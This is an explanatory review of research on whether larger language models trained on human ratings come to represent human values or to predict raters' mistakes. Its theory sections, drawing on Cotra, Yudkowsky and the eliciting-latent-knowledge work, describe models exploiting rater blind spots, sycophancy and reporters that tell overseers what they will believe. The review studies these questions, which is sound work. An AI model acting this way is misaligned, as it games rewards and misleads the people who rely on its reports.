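# How scale changes the balance between predicting raters and representing human values in language models

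## The two concepts and what it means for one to be more salient

Developers shape the behaviour of large language models partly through ratings. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Raters make mistakes, some of which follow patterns that a model could learn. This training might therefore produce a model that gives good answers, or one that gives answers its raters will think are good. Most of the time nobody could tell the two apart. Larger models are better both at judging what is good and at predicting what people will approve of, so it matters which ability grows faster and which one the training builds on.

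### Training on text, then on ratings

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called parameters. A model's scale is its size, which researchers measure by either the number of parameters or the amount of computation used to train it.

In the first stage of training, developers have the network predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each error. Over billions or trillions of examples, the network builds up internal representations, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as patterns that the model learns for itself and that no programmer writes in by hand. The result is a base model, which continues text but isn't specifically trained to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human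 Feedback*, gives an example. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

This further training turns a base model into a post-trained model. Developers usually begin by showing the model examples of requests with suitable answers. They then use ratings, for which a rater sees a request with two or more answers and marks the best one. The rater may be a person or another model standing in for a person. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human ratings as a competitive advantage, although academic work gets comparable results from AI raters.

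Rating every answer by hand would take far too long, so developers train a reward model, which learns from a stock of ratings to score answers in the raters' place. In the standard version the reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the difference between two numbers yields a predicted probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores two points above B, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the choices that raters made. The formula accounts for which answer the rater chose but not for whether that answer is better. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is, in Lambert's words, "at best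 a proxy objective", so developers also limit how far the language model moves from where it started.

Some tasks need no rater. A program can check a sum or test code by running it, and developers now do a good deal of training with such checks. Requests for advice, essays or summaries usually have no automatic check, so training on them still relies on someone's judgment.

### Why predicting text teaches both things

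People write about what they value. A network that has to continue advice columns, court judgments, product reviews and arguments about fairness will predict better if it represents what makes advice good or a ruling fair. People also write down how they react, and they often react badly or too fast. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to take account of what each of them believes and wants, including what Linda does not know. The same is true of a forum thread, where the next comment depends on the goals and temperament of the person who writes it.

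Text about company accounts contains both kinds of lesson. Accounting textbooks explain why a one-off gain should be reported separately from ordinary profit. News stories and investor forums record people celebrating a headline profit and learning months later that it came from a one-off gain. Representing both the accounting rule and people's tendency to overlook it helps a model predict all of this text. Some theorists argue that fallible human judgment is more useful to predict than the correct rule, since fallible people wrote the text.

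### A summary with a hidden error

Suppose a user gives a model a company's annual report and asks for a one-page summary of its finances. The report's main table shows a profit of 12 million, up from 10 million the year before. A footnote on page 47 discloses that 3 million of this came from the sale of a warehouse. Without the sale, profit would have fallen to 9 million. The model produces two drafts, one stating that the business earned more than last year, and the other stating that the underlying business earned less and mentioning the warehouse. A rater with ten minutes checks both drafts against the main table, finds that the first matches it and the second appears not to, and marks the first as better.

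The rater would make this mistake again with the next report of the same kind. A blind spot is a kind of case in which raters reliably misjudge an answer. A divergence case is any single case in which the answer a rater would approve differs from the better answer, as with the two drafts. Besides buried facts, blind spots can involve a preference for long answers, familiar formatting or answers that match the rater's own opinions. This last preference feeds sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) uses that term for seeking human approval in unwanted ways, such as telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth.

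A model could represent two different things about the drafts. Its value concept is its internal representation of what is good, honest or helpful, as distinct from what someone would call so. Applied here, it favours the draft with the warehouse. Its rater-prediction concept is its internal representation of how a rater will judge an answer, the rater's mistakes included, and it favours the draft that matches the table. (The example is a question of accounting on purpose. On contested moral questions people disagree about which answer is better, and then it is harder to say what would count as a divergence case at all.)

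The two concepts agree on most summaries. A draft that miscopies the revenue from the main table or leaves out the company's debts is worse, and the rater will notice. If 20 of 1,000 comparisons involve a buried one-off gain, and the rater gets those wrong and the other 980 right, a perfect value concept matches 980 of the rater's choices and a perfect rater-prediction concept matches all 1,000. The rater-prediction concept therefore fits the labels better, but only by two percentage points, and that advantage depends on how well the model represents the rater. If the model's representation is inaccurate enough to get 50 choices wrong, the value concept fits the labels better. Random slips, such as a misplaced click, matter much less because neither concept can predict them.

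Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, drew this distinction for questions of fact. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and a second component, the reporter, that answers questions about what is happening there. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", gives the answer a human should believe given everything the AI has worked out. Another, the "human simulator", gives the answer a human would believe after watching the camera footage. The two behave identically while the footage is reliable, but if somebody has tampered with the camera, only the direct translator reveals it. Any labelling mistakes in the training data favour the simulator, because it reproduces them.

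Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the same idea into mathematics. They count an answer as honest if it is the most probable one given the model's own beliefs. In symbols, an answer y to a question about Y is honest if P(Y = y | what the model observes) is at least as high as the same probability for every other possible answer. An "evaluation simulator" gives the evaluator's best guess instead. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both throughout training, and they proved two things about such training:

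- If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is the evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce the simulator.

Both results rest on idealised assumptions. Real models do not perform optimally under all conditions, and 20 divergence cases in 1,000 may be too few to affect them. The assumption of indifference is more interesting here, because when two solutions fit the data equally well, real training tends to produce whichever is easier to reach from the model's current state.

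### Accuracy, salience and control over behaviour

Salience refers to that tendency, and people often confuse it with accuracy. A concept's accuracy is how often it gives the right verdict. For the value concept, the right verdict is the better summary, and for the rater-prediction concept, it is the summary the rater picks. A model that misreads the footnote has an inaccurate value concept, which is a different fault from following the rater.

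Salience is how readily training, or a simple probe, picks up a concept that the model already has. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its units. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) suggests that salience could be measured by how well a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, recovers the concept. The paper also lists a good definition of salience as an open problem, so this measure is provisional. Related research uses the term extractability. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on the idea that a feature's influence on a model's decisions can be predicted from how extractable it is after the model has learned to predict text and how much evidence for it later training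 supplies. In the summary example, only those 20 cases separate the two concepts, so a difference in extractability could easily outweigh that evidence.

An inaccurate concept can be more salient than an accurate one. "Raters like the longer answer" is a crude description of raters and often wrong, but length is so easy to detect that a model may learn to use it early in training. Working out how a warehouse sale affects profit takes several steps. A model might do this correctly whenever a user asks directly, yet have no compact representation of the result for training to build on when the user asks for a general summary. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes networks that sometimes favour an easier feature over a harder one that predicts the label better.

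A concept can be easy to read from a model's activations without steering its behaviour. For example, a post-trained model could wrongly write in a summary that profit rose, even though a probe accurately reads from its activations that the underlying profit fell. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. To show that a concept steers the output, researchers have to intervene, for instance by suppressing the features that carry it and checking whether the answer changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues that inspecting the probe's weights cannot replace this test.

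Greater accuracy in larger models therefore does not settle which concept will guide the model. Scale can improve the model's representation of human values and also make the rater easier to predict, so training has better versions of both concepts to draw on. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) distinguish a model's ability to extract a grammatical feature from its bias towards using that feature. The model needs the ability before it can acquire the bias, but having the ability does not guarantee the bias. Which concept guides the model also depends on later training, including how many divergence cases it contained and who labelled them.

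### Two growth rates and a possible crossing

If salience could be put on a single scale, we could compare how each concept's salience changes with model size. Let V be the salience of the value concept, R the salience of the rater-prediction concept, and x the number of tenfold increases in scale above some small starting model. With invented numbers, say V = 40 + 5x and R = 20 + 10x. After three tenfold increases, the value concept still leads by 55 to 50. The two are equal at x = 4, and beyond that the rater-prediction concept leads. Researchers who tested only the first four sizes would find the value concept ahead every time, but they would be wrong to expect the same of much larger models, because the concept that leads today may not be the one that grows faster. The lines also don't have to be straight, since either concept's salience could level off, or grow faster once models know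 more than their raters.

A fair comparison has to use the same models for both measurements, ideally a series that differs in little besides size. Such a series has become harder to find among commercial systems. Bengio and colleagues note that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation when the model is used, so a newer model differs from an older one in much more than scale.

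Both concepts should also be tested on the same pairs of summaries, including the divergence cases. Otherwise, a high score on an ethics quiz and a low score on predicting which film reviews people will like may only mean that the film review task is hard. Researchers should first check that the model represents each concept at all. Warstadt and colleagues require this check in their own design, because a preference between two features is meaningless if the model represents only one of them. The results also depend on whose systematic errors the cases contain. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have salient representations of human behaviour, while a model trained on a smaller model's labels may lack the features it would need to imitate that model's errors. Experiments that use a smaller model in place of human raters may therefore underestimate how often models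 would imitate people.

The common unit is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that as models grow, the accuracy of the value concept rises from 95 to 97 per cent and that of the rater-prediction concept from 60 to 70. The rater-prediction concept improved five times as much in percentage points, but the value concept shed a larger share of its errors, 40 per cent against 25. Which concept improved faster therefore depends on the unit chosen.

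Warstadt and colleagues offer a candidate that avoids this. They trained models on sentences that fitted two rules equally well and tested them on sentences where the rules conflicted. They then added conflicting sentences to the training data, between 0.1 and 1 per cent, to measure how many it took to make a model favour one rule. Researchers could do the same with summaries by training a model on reports without buried gains, testing it on reports like the one with the warehouse, and counting how many correctly labelled divergence cases it needs before it reliably mentions the footnote. In a separate run, they would count how many cases with the rater's mistaken labels it takes to push the model the other way. Because both counts are numbers of examples, they mean the same thing for small and large models. The method requires someone who knows the right answer to every divergence case.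 An auditor could label the warehouse case, but nobody could write the labels for work that no person can check.

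## Theoretical arguments about what scale should favour

Theorists argued about which concept scale should favour before anyone had tried to measure it. Most of the main texts are web essays from 2020 to 2023 that rely on thought experiments rather than data. Both camps expect large models to represent what people value as well as how people judge. They disagree about which concept training can reach more easily, and about how strongly raters' mistakes push training towards predicting the rater.

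### Predicting people and their mistakes

In *Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023), the AI researcher Leo Gao imagines a person who looks at things and says whether they are trees. A good enough fake tree will fool the procedure they use to judge what they see. But the person also wants to identify actual trees. They would accept correction from a biology textbook, and one can imagine the verdict they would reach after studying for as long as necessary. Gao argues that training on text gives a model good reason to learn the procedure, because people write "tree" when something looks like a tree to them. The ideal verdict is much less useful for predicting what people write. It may not even be well defined, since the study might never end or might lead to a wrong answer.

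The same distinction applies to judging answers. In the company summary example, the rater's procedure is a ten-minute check against the main table, and the ideal verdict is the one the rater would reach after reading every footnote. Gao once hoped that developers could find a model's concept of human values and point the model at it, but gave up that hope for two reasons. The concept a model is most likely to form is the rater's procedure, which can be fooled, and a system that searches hard for favourable verdicts will find answers that fool it, like the fake trees.

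This argument is strongest where mistakes never come to light, but they often do. Somebody notices that the tree in the hotel lobby has not dropped a leaf in three years, and the warehouse sale shows up in the following year's profits. People write about these discoveries, so predicting the later text requires the fact as well as the first impression. Gao similarly allows that the concept of what is actually a tree might be useful in the model's best account of the world, or easy to derive from it, and much of Gao's remaining optimism rests on that possibility. But Gao also expects a model's concepts to drift further from human ones as it becomes more capable, especially beyond human level, which would make the derivation harder.

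Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a shorter argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Because these errors are regular, the best predictor of ratings is a psychological theory of raters. The errors must also have short descriptions, such as "raters trust the main table and skip the footnotes", because learning an error that takes pages to describe may not improve a model's predictions enough to be worthwhile.

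Yudkowsky also distinguishes beliefs from goals. Training corrects a model's wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits every case in training and goes wrong elsewhere. On this view, scale would keep improving the model's picture of its raters, which every new rating tests, without making the model more likely to aim at what the raters wanted. The contrast is slightly overstated for concepts, since text about consequences corrects a model's idea of good advice as well as its idea of popular advice. And the point about errors concerns the best possible predictor, which a real model may never become.

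Reinforcement learning could favour predicting raters over representing human values. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) considers a large network that developers train with human feedback on many tasks, from software development to novel-writing. The model loses reward when it gives an honest answer that a rater wrongly dislikes, and gains reward when it exploits a rater's mistake. A model that works out what will score best in each case, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", therefore does as well as an honest model on ordinary cases and better where raters make mistakes. Developers can correct the mistakes they notice, but the model still gains reward by exploiting the rest. Cotra's argument requires a model capable enough to find those mistakes, so it gets stronger with scale.

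### When the truth needs translating

In their story of the guarded diamond, Christiano and colleagues address scale directly by comparing how much the direct translator and the human simulator each have to contain. Suppose both the AI and the human reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing what depends on what, which lets a reasoner work out the probability of things it hasn't seen from things it has. The human's diagram has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The AI's diagram might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports which of the human's options matches its location. The human simulator applies the human's own reasoning to only the AI's actions and the video.

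The simulator's size depends only on the human, while the translator has to handle a bigger and stranger diagram as the AI grows. The translator seems simpler at first because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the AI's terms, whereas the simulator needs all the human's concepts, the relations between them and a method of reasoning. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking how many people are in a room. The answer is easy to translate if the AI represents the world as solid objects, but the translation gets longer if it uses molecules, atoms or fields. They saw no obvious upper limit on its length, although they admit that the physical example can't continue forever, because the physical world is only so complex. If the translation keeps growing, the simulator eventually becomes the simpler of the two.

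Counting computation instead of length favours the translator, because the AI has already worked out where the diamond is. The translator can look up the result, while the simulator has to reason from the video again. This saving might grow as the AI does. It disappears if the training questions take little human reasoning to answer, because the simulator then needs only a small, fixed amount of computation, while the translator may have to consult an enormous number of variables. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a clever choice of questions could preserve the translator's advantage.

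Later proposals had similar problems. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one that would reward reporters whose answers vary with the AI's internal state, on the grounds that a simulator ignores that state. A simulator could still earn the reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video. If simulating the human is much simpler and faster than translating, it remains so even with this extra step.

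These failures are possible, but nobody has estimated how often they would occur. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected a method if they could describe one plausible way it might fail. They also found it plausible, on the face of it, that a model would answer questions by translating its internal knowledge.

Language models change the comparison in two ways. A base model has already learned a good deal about how people reason, because predicting text required it, so most of the human simulator exists before later training begins. The model also learned many of its concepts in human terms from the same text, which keeps the translation short. That second advantage should last as long as the model's knowledge resembles what people have written down.

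### Why values might be the easier target

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) argues the other side, also using trees as an example. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about the trees, but no part of it corresponds to "tree", and picking the trees out would take a long description. In many neural networks, by contrast, a single unit or one direction in the activations responds to trees, although nobody designed it to.

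Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps what matters about a thing from far away and drops the rest. Someone across the field doesn't need the position of each molecule in a trunk, but knowing that the thing is a tree helps them predict its shade and fruit, and what other trees are like. A network can't track every detail, so it does better by using such summaries. Wentworth expects "human" to be a summary of the same kind, with values as one component of it, much as a branching pattern is one component of a tree. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values, which later training could easily pick up.

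Wentworth is far less confident about the later training. Any data on what people want are only a proxy for what they want, and a model with enough of the data can learn how people produced them. Wentworth therefore hopes for ratings that are accurate enough for a model to do well by using a simple concept of values it already has, but too noisy for it to discover that modelling the raters works even better. Wentworth warns that no such level of quality may exist, and gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success even if the model has the simple concept. Multiplying by the 70 per cent chance that it does gives 7 to 14 per cent, which fits the essay's overall estimate of about 10. The best-known argument for the value concept therefore implies about a 90 per cent chance that the default route fails. Wentworth thinks it would most likely fail because developers keep whichever systems seem to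 work, and so select for systems that appear to work whether or not they do.

*AI is easy to control* (2023), an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, is much more hopeful. Belrose and Pope argue that values can't be very complex, because almost everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years, whereas science has to be divided among specialists. They add that language models can already judge the morality of complicated actions. They conclude that a model should learn values before it becomes capable enough to be dangerous, and that a model that has learned morality first would want to stay moral. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, makes a more cautious version of the point about timing. He argues that models have to understand concepts such as helpfulness and harmlessness very early, because early training consists largely of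 human writing.

Neither simplicity nor early learning reliably separates representing human values from predicting raters. Children also learn early how to win praise, often in ways their parents don't notice, and human writing is as full of flattery and successful bluffing as it is of moral judgment. A simple value can also be hard to apply. "Don't mislead the reader" is easy to learn, but recognising that a footnote on page 47 makes a profit figure misleading takes more than a child's understanding of honesty.

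Belrose and Pope's critics accept that models would understand values but ask what would make a model act on them. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* accuses Belrose and Pope's essay of confusing an AI's ability to work out what people want with caring about what they want. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, objects to their argument from human drives, which they consider simple. Byrnes points out that ratings record adults' preferences rather than their drives. The inborn mechanism that makes people laugh may be simple, but the adults who rate jokes have a complex sense of humour. Byrnes finds many of the optimistic claims plausible for systems trained like today's language models, and many of the pessimistic ones too.

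In a comment under Byrnes's post, the researcher Sam Marks argues that even if the simplicity of human values initially inclines a model towards them, training will remove that inclination if ratings consistently favour answers that look good over answers that are good, unless developers stop early enough. Marks also doubts that large models have this inclination, because to a model that knows enough about its own training, "the rater pressed the thumbs-up button" may be about as simple an idea as "the person was happy". A small model can't aim at the button because it doesn't know the button exists, and it can't learn to trick raters until it is able to do so well. Both problems could therefore appear suddenly as models grow, with few signs of them in smaller models.

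### How much information singles out the truth

Collin Burns, first author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, has argued that it takes very little information to identify the truth inside a model. Gao calls the argument excellent but doubts that it helps in practice. Suppose someone had the right answers to a list of yes-or-no questions that no person can answer. A reporter that repeats what people would say should do no better than chance on these questions, while a reporter that states the truth as the model knows it gets right every question the model can answer. If each question eliminates half of the remaining candidates, ten questions, or ten bits of information, are enough to pick one reporter out of about a thousand. As long as the right answers exist, the number of bits needed is small whether or not anyone knows them.

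Burns thinks the number of bits actually needed could be even smaller, because a model probably represents only a few things that resemble truth, such as what is true and what a person would say is true. If there are only those two, one bit is enough to tell them apart. Developers might even be able to supply that bit without knowing any answers, because on questions beyond human knowledge, a representation of human opinion should be near 50%, while the model's own belief should be confident.

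One of Burns's examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It was proved with AI in November 2026, so later training text will include the answer. Burns's reasoning doesn't depend on this example, since any open question can replace it. But the proof shows a weakness in such questions. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so a model of expert opinion would have leaned towards "true" and been right. A question separates the truth from human opinion well only when people are wrong or evenly divided, and it is hard to know in advance which open questions those are.

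The proof also makes Burns's list less hypothetical. Developers could collect questions that AI has recently settled and put them to models trained on older text. This works for mathematics because people can check a proof, but they have no comparable way to check whether advice was wise.

Gao replies that a short description can be very hard for a neural network to find. Burns's argument concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a result, however long that program takes to run. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, so perfect play has a short description in this sense, yet no network has learned it. A network needs machinery that produces the answer in a limited number of steps. If no training case requires translating the model's knowledge into human terms, nothing in training leads the network to develop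 that machinery, and understanding the question is no substitute for it. Gao compares this to a person using a computer that simulates every molecule of a scene. The person understands the question "what is actually happening?" but still has to make sense of the molecules to answer it.

Burns and Gao could both be right. As models grow, choosing between the two concepts may still take only a few bits of information, while translating gets harder. If the model already does that translation for other reasons, only the few bits Burns describes are needed.

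### Counting the cost in bits

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these arguments fit together. It uses an idea from statistics that the best explanation of some data is the one for which the combined length of the explanation and the corrections it needs is shortest.

Let K<sub>V</sub> be the number of bits it takes to specify the value concept, given everything the base model already contains, and K<sub>R</sub> the number for the rater-prediction concept. Raters supply N labels, and a share e of these are wrong in ways that a model could learn. Each time the value concept fails to match one of those labels, the correction costs c bits. The rater-prediction concept needs no such corrections, so it gives the shorter total when

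N × e × c > K<sub>R</sub> − K<sub>V</sub>

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 labels, 2 per cent of them are learnably wrong, and each mismatch adds 3 bits. The mismatches then add 3,000 bits in total, about the size of 60 words of plain text, and rater prediction is favoured if it takes fewer extra bits than that to specify.

The 3 bits come from the standard formula for reward models. In a divergence case, a concept that scores the rater's choice two points above the other answer gives that choice an 88 per cent probability, and a concept that scores it two points below gives it 12 per cent. The first probability is about 7.4 times the second, or 2 to the power of 2.9, so the mismatch adds about 3 bits of loss.

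The compact errors Yudkowsky describes would make the right side of the inequality small. Wentworth, Belrose and Pope give reasons to expect a low K<sub>V</sub>, while Christiano and colleagues describe how it could rise as the translation gets longer. Gao's tree argument implies that K<sub>R</sub> is low, because the base model has already learned how people judge.

Wentworth's window also appears in this calculation. Guessing each label with a coin toss uses 1 bit per label, and the value concept saves about three quarters of that. If the concept takes 6,000 bits to specify, it saves more bits than it uses after roughly 8,000 labels. If rater prediction takes 10,000 bits, predicting the learnable errors makes up for the extra 4,000 after about 67,000 labels. The value concept therefore gives the shortest description between roughly 8,000 and 67,000 labels. The table compares this small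 model with two possible larger ones.

| Model | Bits for value concept | Bits for rater prediction | Difference | Range in which the value concept wins | Winner at 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 to 67,000 labels | Value concept |
| Large, both costs halved | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 to 33,000 labels | Rater prediction |
| Large, value cost falls more | 1,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 | 1,300 to 117,000 labels | Value concept |

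Both large models can represent human values and raters more easily than the small one can, but training favours values in one and raters in the other. Knowing that scale improves a model's grasp of both is therefore not enough to tell which one scale favours. A theory would have to predict how scale changes how much harder one is to represent than the other, and none of these arguments does that with any precision.

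The row with halved costs gives the optimists reason for caution. Halving both costs kept their ratio the same but shrank the difference between them, so the same 1,000 errors were now enough to change which concept was favoured. If scale pushed both costs towards zero while raters kept making learnable errors, those errors would eventually favour rater prediction. The value concept could keep its lead if rater prediction had some cost that scale can't remove. It may have one, because a base model has read a great deal about people in general, but perhaps nothing about the particular raters a company has hired, their instructions or how long they get for each answer.

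The left side of the inequality can also change with scale. The share e includes only errors that the model can learn, so it rises as models get better at spotting patterns, even if the raters stay the same. If e went from 2 to 4 per cent, the threshold would double to 6,000 bits. The threshold would rise further if raters made more errors when judging models that know more than they do.

### Where real training departs from the calculation

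The calculation assumes that training compares two finished explanations and keeps the shorter one. Real training adjusts a base model in small steps, each meant to reduce its current errors, and then stops. Either concept would explain most of the labels at the start, so salience probably decides which one the model moves towards. Once the model has the value concept, only the 2 per cent of labels that don't fit it push the model towards predicting the raters, and developers may stop training before that push has much effect. The usual limit on how far a model may move from its starting point weakens the push further. The more salient concept therefore has an advantage that the bit count leaves out. Weak-to-strong experiments test part of this by training a strong model on labels with known mistakes.

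A model can also mix the two concepts. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 learnable errors come from raters preferring longer answers. A rule that adds a little credit for length might take 100 bits and would save 1,800. The other 400 errors would still take 1,200 bits, so a complete rater-prediction concept would be favoured only if it needed less than 1,300 bits more than the value concept alone, instead of less than 3,000. Training might well stop at this mixture, leaving a model that mostly selects answers for quality but makes them too long. None of the theorists' arguments rules that out, and it would be much less alarming than a model that searches for weaknesses in its raters.

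Reinforcement learning departs from the calculation in another way, because the model writes the answers that get scored. Suppose that 2 per cent of its early answers fall into a blind spot and score better than they should. Training makes such answers more common, and so produces more of the cases that favour rater prediction. If such answers reached 20 per cent, a fresh set of 50,000 ratings would contain 10,000 learnable errors instead of 1,000, and the threshold would rise from 3,000 bits to 30,000.

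That can happen only if the scores reproduce the raters' mistake. The scores usually come from a reward model, which could also have learned either concept from the ratings. If it learned something close to the value concept but not the raters' habit of skipping footnotes, it won't reward a summary for leaving out the warehouse. It may have other faults, such as giving high scores to odd answers unlike anything in its training data, and the language model can learn to exploit those without learning anything about people.

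## How well models of different sizes represent moral concepts

Whether scale favours the value concept depends partly on how much easier that concept becomes to represent as models grow. Researchers have not measured this in bits, but they have compared the moral judgments of small and large models and looked for moral concepts inside them. Larger models' judgments generally agree more with people's. It is harder to show that this agreement comes from a value concept, because a model that only predicted people well would give the same answers.

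### Agreement with people in life-and-death dilemmas

The widest comparison by model size is *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), which tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. It used dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone. Some configurations used extended reasoning, in which the model writes out its working before it answers.

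The 10,000 dilemmas varied nine factors: the characters' age, sex, social status, fitness and species, how many there were, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to save them. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changed a model's choices on average. If a model spares a group 70 per cent of the time when its members are young and 30 per cent when they are elderly, the effect of age is 0.40. The nine effects together make a profile, and the distance between a model's profile and the average human one is

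D = √[(m<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>1</sub>)² + (m<sub>2</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>)² + … + (m<sub>9</sub> − h<sub>9</sub>)²]

where each m is an effect for the model and each h the same effect for people. A model that differs from people by 0.3 on every factor has a distance of 0.9.

This distance fell roughly in proportion to S<sup>−0.10</sup>, where S is the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces the distance by about 21 per cent. A thousandfold increase halves it, so the model in the example would still differ from people by about 0.15 on each factor. Size accounts for only half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50), and small models vary the most. A curve on which each tenfold increase removes a fixed amount of distance, instead of a fixed share, fits almost as well (R² = 0.47). The data are therefore a weak basis for predicting the distance for models larger than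 those in the sample.

The trend held when Takemoto accounted for differences between model families. Release date had no additional effect, but 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, a short period in which to detect one. The sizes of commercial models are estimates, since their developers don't publish them. Most importantly, Takemoto favoured post-trained models, because base models often give unusable answers to such prompts. If developers post-train their large models more carefully than their small ones, some of the 21 per cent is due to post-training rather than size.

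Extended reasoning brought models' moral judgments closer to people's, and small models gained the most. Takemoto's fitted coefficients imply that it shortens the distance by about 30 per cent for a model with 1 billion parameters, 20 per cent at 10 billion and 9 per cent at 100 billion, and that the benefit disappears at around 500 billion. Takemoto attributes this to very large models already doing much of the reasoning without writing it down. That seems plausible, since a small model that can't weigh age, numbers and legality all at once could still consider them one at a time in text. If so, scale partly improves how well models combine moral considerations that small models already represent.

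A shorter distance also doesn't always mean a better judgment. Where participants favoured high-status people, a model that ignores status scores worse than one that shares their bias. Most participants also came from Western countries, so the target mainly reflects average opinion there.

### Moral judgments before post-training

Researchers have to test base models to separate the effects of scale from those of post-training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested the base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with two base models from other families. One test drew on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' everyday moral judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. When asked directly, the 8-billion-parameter model did barely better than chance,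 while the 70-billion-parameter model got about 75 per cent right.

They then used Internal Coherence Maximization, which needs no human labels. It labels a few examples at random, then keeps adding and revising labels to make each one easier for the model to predict from the others and to remove contradictions. The resulting labels matched the human ones at least 81 per cent of the time in all four models, so the small Llama contained far more moral knowledge than its direct answers revealed. The method seems to work only for concepts that are already salient to the base model, so this is also some evidence that small models have a salient concept of everyday morality, or of what people say about it.

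Size still helped on harder questions. Alizadeh and colleagues also used ETHICS, a benchmark that tests moral judgment under several ethical theories, and the larger Llama beat the smaller one by about 12 percentage points on average. With the new method, the small model rose from 65 to 86 per cent on everyday morality, but only from 52 to 60 on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant. The large model rose from 76 to 82 on those questions. But OLMo 2, with 13 billion parameters, did about as well across the benchmark as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so training data or methods can make up for a large difference in size.

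Other tests of base models provide less evidence about scale. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compared how an OLMo 3 base model judges a choice with what it picks when the prompt makes it the one acting. Across 359 scenarios, the model gave the rule-breaking option 4.1 percentage points more probability when acting than when judging, and 2.4 points of that gap remained after the researchers removed the incentive to break the rule. A model's choices can thus differ from its judgments before any rater has seen its answers. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models from three families refused 48 per cent of harmful requests on average, against 90 per cent for their chat versions. However, the test counted phrases such as "As an AI" as refusals, so a base model could be counted as refusing just because it continued chatbot transcripts from its training data.

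### What probes find inside the networks

A model's answers depend on both what it represents and how it uses those representations. To study the representations alone, researchers often train a linear probe, which predicts a property from a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. Training the probe doesn't change the model. Because a weighted sum can do little computation itself, a successful probe suggests that the model has already computed the property. The probe's weights also define a direction in activation space, so researchers can measure how closely two concepts are related by comparing their directions.

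Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes on three base models from the OLMo family. The probes covered the six concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each probe was trained to distinguish sentences that raise one concern from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, all six probes reached 100 per cent accuracy at their best layer, although the test sets were so small that the true figure could be below 80. In checkpoints from early in this model's training, average accuracy rose from chance to 97 per cent in the first 5,000 steps and hardly changed over the next 31,000.

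Reblitz-Richardson also compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The six moral directions had an average cosine of about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The model therefore represents the moral concerns separately, but their directions share something, which might be morality or only emotional charge. The directions were arranged in nearly the same way at 7 billion parameters, where their average cosine ranged from 0.19 to 0.24 depending on the layer.

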